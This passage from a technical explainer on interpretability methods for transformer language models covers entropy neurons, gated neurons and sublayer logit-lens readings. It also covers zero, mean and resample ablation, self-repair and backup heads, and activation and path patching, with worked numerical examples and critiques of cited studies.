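A researcher would not notice the problem from the attribution. When the neuron is active, the other components' shares are all half what they would otherwise be, and they add up correctly to 2, 1 and 0.

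The effect depends strongly on the size of the vector. A vector half as long as the rest of the stream would lengthen the stream by only 12%, and a vector a tenth as long by 0.5%. So entropy neurons have unusually large weights, which is how Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in GPT-2 Medium. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. When they increased its activation, the divisor and the entropy both rose, while the ranking of the correct next token hardly changed. A neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction had the reverse effect, making the model more confident.

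Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalisation. They set a last-layer neuron to its average activation and recorded the change in the model's loss twice, first recalculating the normalisation's divisor and then holding it fixed. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the effect with the divisor fixed was only a small fraction of the total.

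Stolfo and colleagues traced this to the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small, through which about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. The team found neurons of this type in all five model families it examined: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2.

In one experiment, GPT-2 Small received a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model becomes very confident during the copy because it can continue the text by repeating the first passage. Preventing one entropy neuron from exceeding its average activation on the first passage made the model even more confident, reducing its output entropy by up to 70%. Someone relying on direct attribution to explain why a model's confidence drops in its last layer could overlook this neuron.

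Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Direct attribution does detect these neurons, but it can miss them depending on which tokens are compared. If Paris and Lyon were equally common, such a neuron would contribute nothing to their logit difference, however much it changed the rest of the distribution.

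### Gated neurons can reverse their effect

Most recent models use gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron has two input vectors instead of one:

neuron output = Swish(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in) × w_out

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. When the gate is open, the sign of x · w_in determines whether the neuron adds w_out to the residual stream or subtracts it. The same neuron can therefore raise the scores of a set of tokens on one prompt and lower them on another, so its output weights alone no longer determine whether it predicts those tokens or suppresses them.

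*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a late neuron in OLMo-7B whose output vector suppresses "when". But if the context calls for a time-related word and "when" is not yet a candidate, the neuron's activation is negative, so it promotes "when".

Neurons can be classified by comparing what they detect with what they write. An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it detects, while a depletion neuron removes some of it. Across 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the typical neuron tended towards enrichment in the early-middle layers and towards depletion in the final layers. In GPT-2, depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers, so conclusions about its late neurons may not carry over to gated models.

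Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late depletion neurons may be responsible for the "residual sharpening" stage that Lad and colleagues proposed. Their evidence comes from weights and a few hand-picked neurons, and they left removal experiments, which could test the idea, to future work. Such experiments matter because, in one of their own cases, a last-layer neuron with the weights of a depletion neuron for "again" instead reinforced "again" when that word was already weakly present.

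### Readings before and after each sublayer

Another method is to apply the logit lens immediately before and after each attention and MLP sublayer and attribute the change to that sublayer. Unlike direct attribution, this recalculates the normalisation at every step, so it can capture changes in scale.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used this method in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study why models miscount letters. They gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers equally split among 1, 2 and 3. They tested 12 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was generally close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

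The models nevertheless contained information about the correct count. Datta and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the count from the residual stream. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

They then took about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly and measured the probability of the answer it gave minus the probability of the correct one. The table shows how much this gap widened across the late sublayers of two base models.

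| Sublayer | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP block | about 4 points | negligible |
| Last layer's attention heads | about 9 points | about 0.2 points |
| Last MLP block | about 8 points | about 7.5 points |

Datta and colleagues conclude that late MLP blocks suppress the correct answer, as do the final attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B. They call these components "negative circuits" and report similar patterns in the larger and instruction-tuned models.

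The readings don't justify the word "suppress", because the gap can widen even when the correct answer becomes more likely. For example, if the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and that of the correct one rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the gap triples. This may have happened in Qwen2.5-3B. Datta and colleagues say that its final layer raised the probability of the usual answer, "1", by about 30%, but their figures for that layer's sublayers add up to a widening of only 17 points. If both figures are percentage points for the same prompts, the correct answer must have gained about 13 points.

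A general rise in confidence would also widen the probability gap between the wrong answer and the correct one. If the wrong answer, the correct answer and a third option have logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, doubling all three logits widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.42, even though the change isn't specific to the correct answer.

The selection of prompts adds to the problem. Llama-3.2-3B's answers are close to random guesses, and the measurement uses only prompts it got wrong. On those prompts, the correct count must score lower than the model's answer at the output, so the gap has to appear at some layer. Where it appears is still a finding, but the logit lens can make an earlier decision look late if it decodes the earlier layers badly. Running the same measurement on correctly answered prompts would have helped. If the last MLP block increased the correct answer's lead there by a similar amount,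 it would be strengthening whichever answer was already ahead.

The division of credit between attention and MLP blocks is uncertain, because equal changes in logits can produce unequal changes in probability. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers with equal logits, and the attention heads and then the MLP block each raise the wrong answer's logit by 1 relative to the right answer's. The wrong answer's probability goes from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.88. The attention heads appear to contribute 23 points and the MLP block only 15, although both changed the logits by the same amount. The 9 and 8 points in Qwen2.5-3B therefore don't show that its attention heads mattered more.

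Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, copying activations from one counting prompt into a run on another prompt with a different word or letter. They found no head specialised in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. One head in Qwen2.5-3B, L32 H4, reduced the correct answer's lead by 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts. They take this as support for late suppression and place the head in the final layer. But Qwen2.5-3B is usually listed as having 36 layers, in which case layer 32 is not the last.

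The patching experiments included only pairs in which the model favoured the correct answer on the original prompt, whereas the lens readings came only from prompts it got wrong. Patching therefore gives causal evidence of the head's negative effect when the model favours the correct answer, but that effect may not explain the model's errors. Datta and colleagues also did not remove the late MLP blocks, the components they blame most consistently, to see whether the correct answer recovered.

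The evidence therefore falls well short of supporting the term "negative circuits". A circuit requires connections between its components, and the study does not establish any between the late attention heads and MLP blocks. The results also fit another explanation, in which too little information about the count reaches the end of the prompt and the late layers fall back on a default answer. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that probing and patching "don't guarantee a complete causal picture". A safer description is that, on wrongly answered prompts, the chosen answer's lead over the correct one grows across the last MLP block in both models, and across the last attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B.

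### Regularities that are not token scores

Researchers can take the same before-and-after measurements of quantities that have nothing to do with particular tokens. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, applied them to effective rank, which describes how varied the vectors at the different positions of a prompt are. The calculation starts by subtracting the average vector from all of them and computing the covariance between every pair of positions. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix show how much of the variation lies along each independent pattern. Dividing them by their total gives shares p, and

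effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective rank is 4 when four patterns each account for a quarter of the variation, and about 1.2 when one pattern accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each.

In 14 models answering questions from 12 benchmarks, effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and rose again towards the end. To see how each type of sublayer affected it, Eliasof measured it before and after the attention heads, and again after the MLP block, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks. At the minimum, the attention heads raised effective rank by an average of 5.4% and the MLP block lowered it by 6.6%. The directions were the same in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

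This result is clear about the minimum, but it doesn't explain the late rise. In Qwen2.5-7B the minimum comes only about 11% of the way through the network, and the sublayers near the top may behave differently. The figures for Pythia could also depend on the order in which the outputs are added. Its heads and MLP block run in parallel, so the MLP block never receives the state "after attention but before the MLP block", and adding the MLP block's output first would be equally valid.

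Before-and-after differences always add up to the total change, because the value after one sublayer is the value before the next. This would be true even in a network with random weights, so it is no evidence that the change has been attributed to the right sublayers. Each difference also measures a sublayer's effect only given everything that came before it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the MLP block at the minimum may lower effective rank by cancelling some of what the heads have just written. If a researcher removed those heads, the MLP block would receive a different input and might no longer lower effective rank.

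## Removing components and the compensation that follows

Ablation is a more direct test of what a model would do without a component, which readings from an unmodified run can't show. The researcher replaces the component's output with another value, runs the rest of the network as usual and measures how the behaviour changes. For instance, to study Paris's growing lead over Lyon, a researcher might ablate the last MLP block and check whether the lead still grows. The result depends on the replacement value and on how the remaining components respond to it.

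### Three replacement values

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero to test what happens when the component adds nothing. But most components have a nonzero average output, and later components may rely on it. If an MLP block adds roughly the same vector on every prompt and the next layer needs that vector to work properly, zeroing the block will damage many behaviours that it doesn't specifically contribute to.

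Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. It keeps whatever is constant across the set and tests the part that varies, so the choice of set matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification. If a sentence first mentions Mary and John together and then continues "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". They found zero ablation noisy and used averages instead. Averaging over such sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the model uses to rule out John. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template so that the grammar stayed the same.

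Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another prompt, usually an unrelated one. This tests how much it matters that the output came from the original prompt. The result depends on which prompt supplies the replacement, so researchers average over several. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 replacement prompts in *The Hydra Effect* and found that the effect of the ablation varied substantially between them.

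All three methods can put a model into states that it never reaches in use. A component may never output zero. If a head adds 3 to a logit on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest, its average of 1.5 never occurs either. A resampled output does occur, but it comes from a different prompt than the one the rest of the network is processing, so the combination may be impossible.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how ablating a head distorts the final normalisation by changing its divisor. A smaller divisor enlarges every remaining contribution. They ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head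 sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively. To limit the distortion, they suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

### A worked example

Suppose the logit for Paris exceeds the logit for Lyon by 2. A late head contributes +3 to this difference. A late MLP block reads the head's output and writes back minus two thirds of it, contributing −2. All other components together contribute +1. The head's average contribution over many prompts is 1.5.

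| Intervention | Other components | Head | MLP block | Paris's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +3 | −2 | 2 |
| Head set to zero | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head set to its average | +1 | +1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| MLP block set to zero | +1 | +3 | 0 | 4 |
| Both set to zero | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head set to zero, MLP block held at −2 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Zeroing the head takes away 3, but the lead falls by only 1 because the MLP block no longer has anything to subtract. Rushing and Nanda define compensation, which they call self-repair, for the logit of the correct token. The same definition works for a logit difference:

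compensation = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Zeroing the head gives a compensation of −1 − (−3) = 2, and setting it to its average gives −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1. In both cases the MLP block offsets two thirds of the loss. But the lead falls twice as far under zero ablation as under mean ablation, so the size of an ablation effect means little unless the replacement value is known.

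Zeroing the head alone lowers the lead by 1, and zeroing the MLP block alone raises it by 2. Zeroing both lowers the lead from 2 to 1, whereas the sum of the separate effects would raise it to 3.

Joint removal can also distinguish between two kinds of compensation, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure and self-repair. The MLP block above is an example of erasure because it always cancels part of the head's output. An example of self-repair is a backup head that contributes nothing while the first head is working and +2 when the first head is missing. If this backup head replaces the MLP block and the other components contribute −1, Paris again leads by 2, and zeroing the first head again reduces the lead to 1. But zeroing both heads reduces it to −1, a drop of 3, whereas zeroing the first head and the erasing MLP block together lowers the lead by only 1.

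### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues discovered compensation by accident. They had identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated all three, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. Other heads now affected the output directly, and the team labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these already behaved much like name movers before the ablation.

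They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had taught the model to cope with missing parts. They also found that the model still performed well without any single MLP block after the first, but couldn't do the task when they ablated all of them together. Null results for individual blocks therefore don't show that the MLP blocks as a group are unnecessary.

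McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They ablated whole attention and MLP layers on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how each later layer's direct effect on the top token changed. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

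The ablation results suggest that late MLP layers lower the top token's logit in response to earlier attention layers, and they are better evidence for this than readings from an unmodified run. But the experiment ablated whole layers, so it doesn't identify the heads or neurons involved.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one case at the level of a single head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, making "war" more likely. To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they kept only the parts of its output that fit the description and replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on predictions for web text, measured by KL divergence. The head also raises the entropy of the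 output, and removing its direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

Copy suppression leads to compensation because a suppression head subtracts less when earlier heads stop predicting the token. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, L10H7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Backup heads compensate by adding more, because the name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the name, whereas it makes suppression heads attend more.

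A later experiment also points to two separate mechanisms. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time reduced copy suppression almost to zero, while the backup response grew. A second test left the retrieval heads running but blocked their direct output to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads' contribution rose, while the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to something other than the loss of that direct input.

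### Partial, noisy and partly due to normalisation

Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation in ordinary text by ablating individual heads in several model families. On average, later components partly made up for the loss of many late heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the logit. They concluded that compensation was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

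Some of it requires no response from any head or MLP block. Suppose a researcher ablates a head in the last layer and nothing downstream changes except the final normalisation's divisor, from S to S′. Then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so the compensation is 0.29, or 58% of the head's direct effect. A 2% change in the divisor can compensate this much because it rescales the whole logit, which is much larger than the head's direct effect.

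Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to exclude extreme values, and treat the estimate as rough.

Some of the remaining compensation comes from neurons that erase less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last MLP block offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the prompt, so an MLP block can compensate regularly without relying on a fixed group of neurons. In Pythia-160M, on the tokens where compensation for a head was strongest, no neuron was among the ten most helpful more than 16% of the time.

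### Joint removals and matched random controls

A dormant backup contributes nothing until another component fails, so ablating it alone has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any score based on its activation, gradient and individual ablation effect. To find backups, they ablate each head in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows.

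In their version of the name task, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The new ranking placed a backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Fixing the normalisation divisors raised the 94% to 98%, so normalisation doesn't explain these backups.

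Removing any three heads might change which others matter. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and changed the output. After removing one of these sets, their method ranked a backup above another head only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This is a good control because removing three heads chosen purely at random would probably do little damage, and almost any important set would stand out by comparison.

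Another of their controls is less favourable to the method. They removed the name movers along with the eight heads the method ranked highest, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart, and using eight random heads instead of the top-ranked ones gave a gap of 1.24, which is not much worse. The method did better when they removed the name movers and held eight other heads at their original outputs, which prevents those heads from compensating. This lowered the logit difference by 0.90 for the top-ranked heads and by an average of 0.27 for random ones. The top-ranked heads do seem to contribute to the compensation, but they don't reliably match the known backup group.

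For a late MLP block, the best controls are other MLP blocks at similar depth with outputs of similar size. A random attention head's output would usually be too small for a fair comparison. But the last quarter of a 32-layer model contains only eight MLP blocks, which leaves at most seven controls, so an effect somewhat larger than theirs could easily be chance.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation does have a single explanation. In their view, later components always respond in fixed proportion to an earlier component's signal, like the MLP block in the worked example, so ablation reveals an existing response rather than switching on a new one.

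Their main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in only one attribute, such as the name of a city. The team measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs.

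The study examined units smaller than heads and MLP blocks, which it called directions. Most were single neurons, and the rest were parts of a head's or MLP block's output. In each model, swapping the activations of one or two neurons, the "core", for their activations on the partner statement cut the margin by 53–57%.

The dose measures how much of this true/false signal remains. Let a be the core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ the difference a′ − a. A dose λ sets the activation to

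activation = m − λΔ/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the true/false signal, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement. An ablation that sets the activation to some value v therefore gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The table applies this to two invented pairs.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the true statement | 6 | 5 |
| Activation on the false partner | 2 | 4 |
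| Dose from zero ablation of the true statement | −2 | −9 |
| Dose from setting the activation to a dataset average of 4 | 0 | −1 |

The same mean ablation removes the signal in pair A but fully reverses it in pair B. Zero ablation pushes the signal past full reversal in both pairs. With resample ablation, how much the signal changes depends on the donor prompt. Researchers who use these methods therefore change the signal by a different amount on each prompt, without choosing that amount.

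For each later direction, Ahmad and colleagues held the core at a given dose, replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall, E(λ), is positive if the direction supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. They propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no true/false signal, and the slope γ measures how strongly the contribution depends on that signal. A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. For one last-layer neuron in Mistral-7B, own is about −0.39 and γ is about −0.40. According to the fitted line, the neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 in an ordinary run and by 0.39 when the core is neutral, and has almost no effect when the core's signal is reversed.

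The team chose candidate directions from the weights alone, selecting those that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The core could influence 81 of them. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays), seven had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements, and then tested it at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. But these test doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve should do well. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a quadratic curve about a sixth. As they acknowledge, the test shows that the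 response is smooth and roughly linear, but it doesn't show that a straight line is the best description. Beyond a dose of −1 the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines.

Normalisation explained little of this. For three prominent counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, changes in the final divisor accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. Changes in the divisor also can't explain why some directions went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. These findings are compatible with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deletion tends to. Ahmad and colleagues say their result doesn't carry over to deletions.

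They also tested the law on GPT-2 Small's name task, applying doses to two of the name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had the largest slope, seven times the next largest. This fits the earlier evidence that L10H7 responds to the name movers all the time.

### How far the single-cause claim holds

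The claim is weaker for backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that backup behaviour releases a coupling "already active in the clean model". But a direction with own = 1 and γ = −1 would count as a counterweight while behaving just like a dormant backup. It would contribute nothing in an ordinary run, 1 when the core is neutral and 2 when the core's signal is reversed. One of the 52 counterweights, a direction in a Mistral head with own = 0.30 and γ = −0.08, supports the correct verdict in ordinary runs. The label "counterweight" therefore covers both directions that always oppose the verdict and directions that help more when the core fails.

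The fitted lines also describe averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a direction switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, its average response could still be close to a straight line. The results therefore don't rule out abrupt switching in individual prompts, and they don't explain why compensation varies so much from token to token.

The experiments mainly cover one true/false task, read at one token. The team selected the 81 directions for their connection to words about truth, from models with hundreds of thousands of neurons each, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere. The law also applies only to doses between −1 and 1, and ordinary ablations often fall outside that range. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation of one name mover did so for 40% of prompt pairs.

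The study makes a good case that some compensation, including copy suppression, is a constant response that ablation reveals. It doesn't show that all compensation arises this way, and normalisation remains a separate cause of compensation when researchers delete a component.

### Removing a single direction

Some researchers ablate a direction in the residual stream instead of a component. They train a linear probe to read some quantity from a layer, remove the probe's direction, and treat any loss of task accuracy as a measure of how much the model depends on the quantity. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this does not test necessity, because the quantity usually remains readable afterwards.

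Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). If later layers read the second copy, the model performs as well as before, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need y. If later layers read the first copy, performance drops sharply even though the layer still contains y.

Jiang tested this in small transformers and recurrent networks trained to track whether a count was odd or even, the result of a series of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. After removing one direction, he trained a new probe on the altered layer. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

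He then kept removing directions and retraining the probe until it did no better than chance or he had removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions. On the odd/even and permutation tasks, removing one direction had reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. Random removal had a larger effect on the bracket task, where removing 100 random directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 31–64%.

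The same approach had large effects in language models with 130 and 160 million parameters fine-tuned on the odd/even task, although probes could often still read part of the answer. These are small models on artificial tasks, and the method removes only what a linear probe can read. It also removes information from a layer without identifying the head or MLP block that wrote it. Even so, if ablating a single "suppression direction" in a late layer has no effect, that is no reason to believe the model doesn't depend on the information.

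### What a null result and a positive result justify

If ablating a late MLP block leaves a regularity unchanged, the rest of the network can produce the regularity without the block's usual output, at least on those prompts and with that replacement value. The block may still help produce it in ordinary runs. In the backup example, if the second head contributed 3 instead of 2 when the first was missing, ablating the first head would change nothing, even though that head is the only positive contributor in the intact model.

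A null result is much more convincing if it persists when the researcher also ablates likely substitutes or holds later components at their original outputs. In the worked example, holding the MLP block at −2 while zeroing the head lowers the lead by 3, the head's full direct effect. The researcher should also look at individual prompts, because large effects in opposite directions can average to nearly zero.

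If ablating the block removes the regularity and ablating matched random blocks doesn't, the regularity depends on that block under the conditions of the test. An effect that appears under zero ablation but not under mean or resample ablation probably comes from losing the block's constant output, so it is weak evidence about how the block processes the prompt.

Even a well-controlled positive result doesn't show that the block produces the regularity. In the worked example, the MLP block lowers Paris's lead by 2. Zeroing the block ends this suppression, but so does zeroing the head, because the block then has nothing to subtract. The suppression requires both, although only the MLP block does the subtracting. To find out what each contributes, a researcher would have to control what the head passes to the block while leaving the rest of the run intact.

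## Replacing activations with those from another prompt

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a second prompt, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. This shows the effect of changing one piece of information in that output. A refinement called path patching can change what a head passes to one MLP block while everything else in the run stays the same.

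### One patch, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the last MLP block helps a model complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher chooses a contrasting prompt of the same length, such as "The capital of Italy is". Researchers call the original prompt the clean prompt and the contrasting one the corrupted prompt, even though it contains no errors.

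The model runs on the clean prompt, and the researcher stores the block's output at the last token. The model then runs on the corrupted prompt, with the stored output in place of the block's own. The result is the fraction of the difference between the two prompts that the patch restores:

restored fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If Paris leads Rome by 4 on the clean prompt, trails by 2 on the corrupted prompt and leads by 1 after the patch, the restored fraction is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. If Paris instead trails by 3.5 after the patch, the fraction is −0.25, which means the patch moved the model further from the clean answer.

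The contrasting prompt determines what the test can detect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" picks out components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation picks out components that handle the language. A component that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, which is a limitation for late-layer regularities. If a last-layer neuron lowered the logit of "the" by the same amount on every prompt, no pair of prompts would reveal it, although zero ablation would.

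Patching and ablation can disagree without either being wrong. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows in a simplified model that the effect of ablation depends on the size of a component's activation, while the effect of patching depends on how much the activation differs between the prompts. If the activation is 10 on one prompt and 10.5 on the other, zero ablation on the first prompt changes it by 10, while patching in the value from the second changes it by 0.5.

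### Why the two directions give different answers

Copying a component's clean output into the corrupted run, known as denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. The reverse, known as noising, copies its corrupted output into the clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component combines their outputs to produce the behaviour. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches A alone.

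| How the later component combines A and B | Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AND: it needs both | Nothing restored | Behaviour lost |
| OR: it needs either | Behaviour fully restored | Nothing lost |
| Sum: each contributes half | Half restored | Half lost |

Denoising one component at a time would miss both A and B in the AND case, and noising one at a time would miss both in the OR case. Backup heads resemble the OR case. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. These labels are reliable only if the cut-offs for noising and denoising are equally strict. Otherwise, some additive connections are mislabelled as AND or OR.

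Denoising also tends to overstate the importance of late components. When a researcher copies the last MLP block's output from the clean run, that output already reflects every earlier layer's processing of the clean prompt. If a head in layer 12 retrieves "France" and a later block turns it into "Paris", copying the last block's output may restore the answer only because that block passes "Paris" on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling such a component "the mechanism", since other components may be equally sufficient and the behaviour may not need this one.

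### Separating direct and indirect effects

When a researcher patches a head, every later component can respond. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes. In the earlier example, an MLP block reads a late head's output and cancels two thirds of it. Suppose the head contributes nothing on the contrasting prompt.

| Where the head's contrasting output goes | Head | MLP block | Everything else | Paris's lead |
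|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original run) | +3 | −2 | +1 | 2 |
| Everywhere (ordinary patching) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Only to the final sum | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Only to the MLP block | +3 | 0 | +1 | 4 |

Ordinary patching shows a net effect of 1. Path patching shows that the head adds 3 directly and takes away 2 through the block.

Wang and colleagues use four runs to measure how a head affects a chosen receiver, such as a later head. They first run the model on the original and contrasting prompts and store the outputs. In the third run, they use the original prompt but insert the head's output from the contrasting prompt, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what reaches the receiver. In the last run, they change only the receiver's input, setting it to the recorded value. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, this measures the head's direct effect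 on the logits.

This version holds only attention heads fixed, so the "direct" effect of a head can still include effects that pass through MLP blocks. Researchers who want to separate the contributions of heads and MLP blocks should hold the MLP blocks fixed too. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) does this by fixing every downstream component except the receiver. Researchers usually work backwards, first finding the heads with the largest direct effects on the logits and then the heads that feed into those.

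Path patching can also test a whole explanation of a behaviour. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) starts with a list of the routes through the model that supposedly matter, patches all the others and checks how much the model's loss changes. If the list is complete, the loss should stay the same on every example.

### A suppression that the late MLP blocks didn't seem to carry

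In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used patching to test a guess about late MLP blocks in a version of Qwen3-4B with 36 layers, numbered from 0. In one experiment, the model classified goals as short-term or long-term. A typical pair contrasted cooking a warm dinner for the family with becoming a top chef in the city. They used 160 pairs that the model classified correctly and denoised in both directions, once with "short" as the clean answer and once with "long".

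They began by patching the whole residual stream at the last token. Patching at layers 0–19 had no detectable effect on the logit difference, while patching at layer 27 restored about 80% of it. The clean answer's log-probability recovered first, reaching half of its total change by layer 22. The wrong answer's log-probability fell later, reaching half of its total change at layer 25 when the clean answer was "short" and at layer 27 when it was "long". It reached 90% at layers 32 and 35, respectively.

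Next, they patched the combined output of each layer's attention heads. Four layers (21, 24, 26 and 30) stood out, and patching them raised the correct answer much more than it lowered the wrong one. The team therefore guessed that late MLP blocks suppressed the wrong answer.

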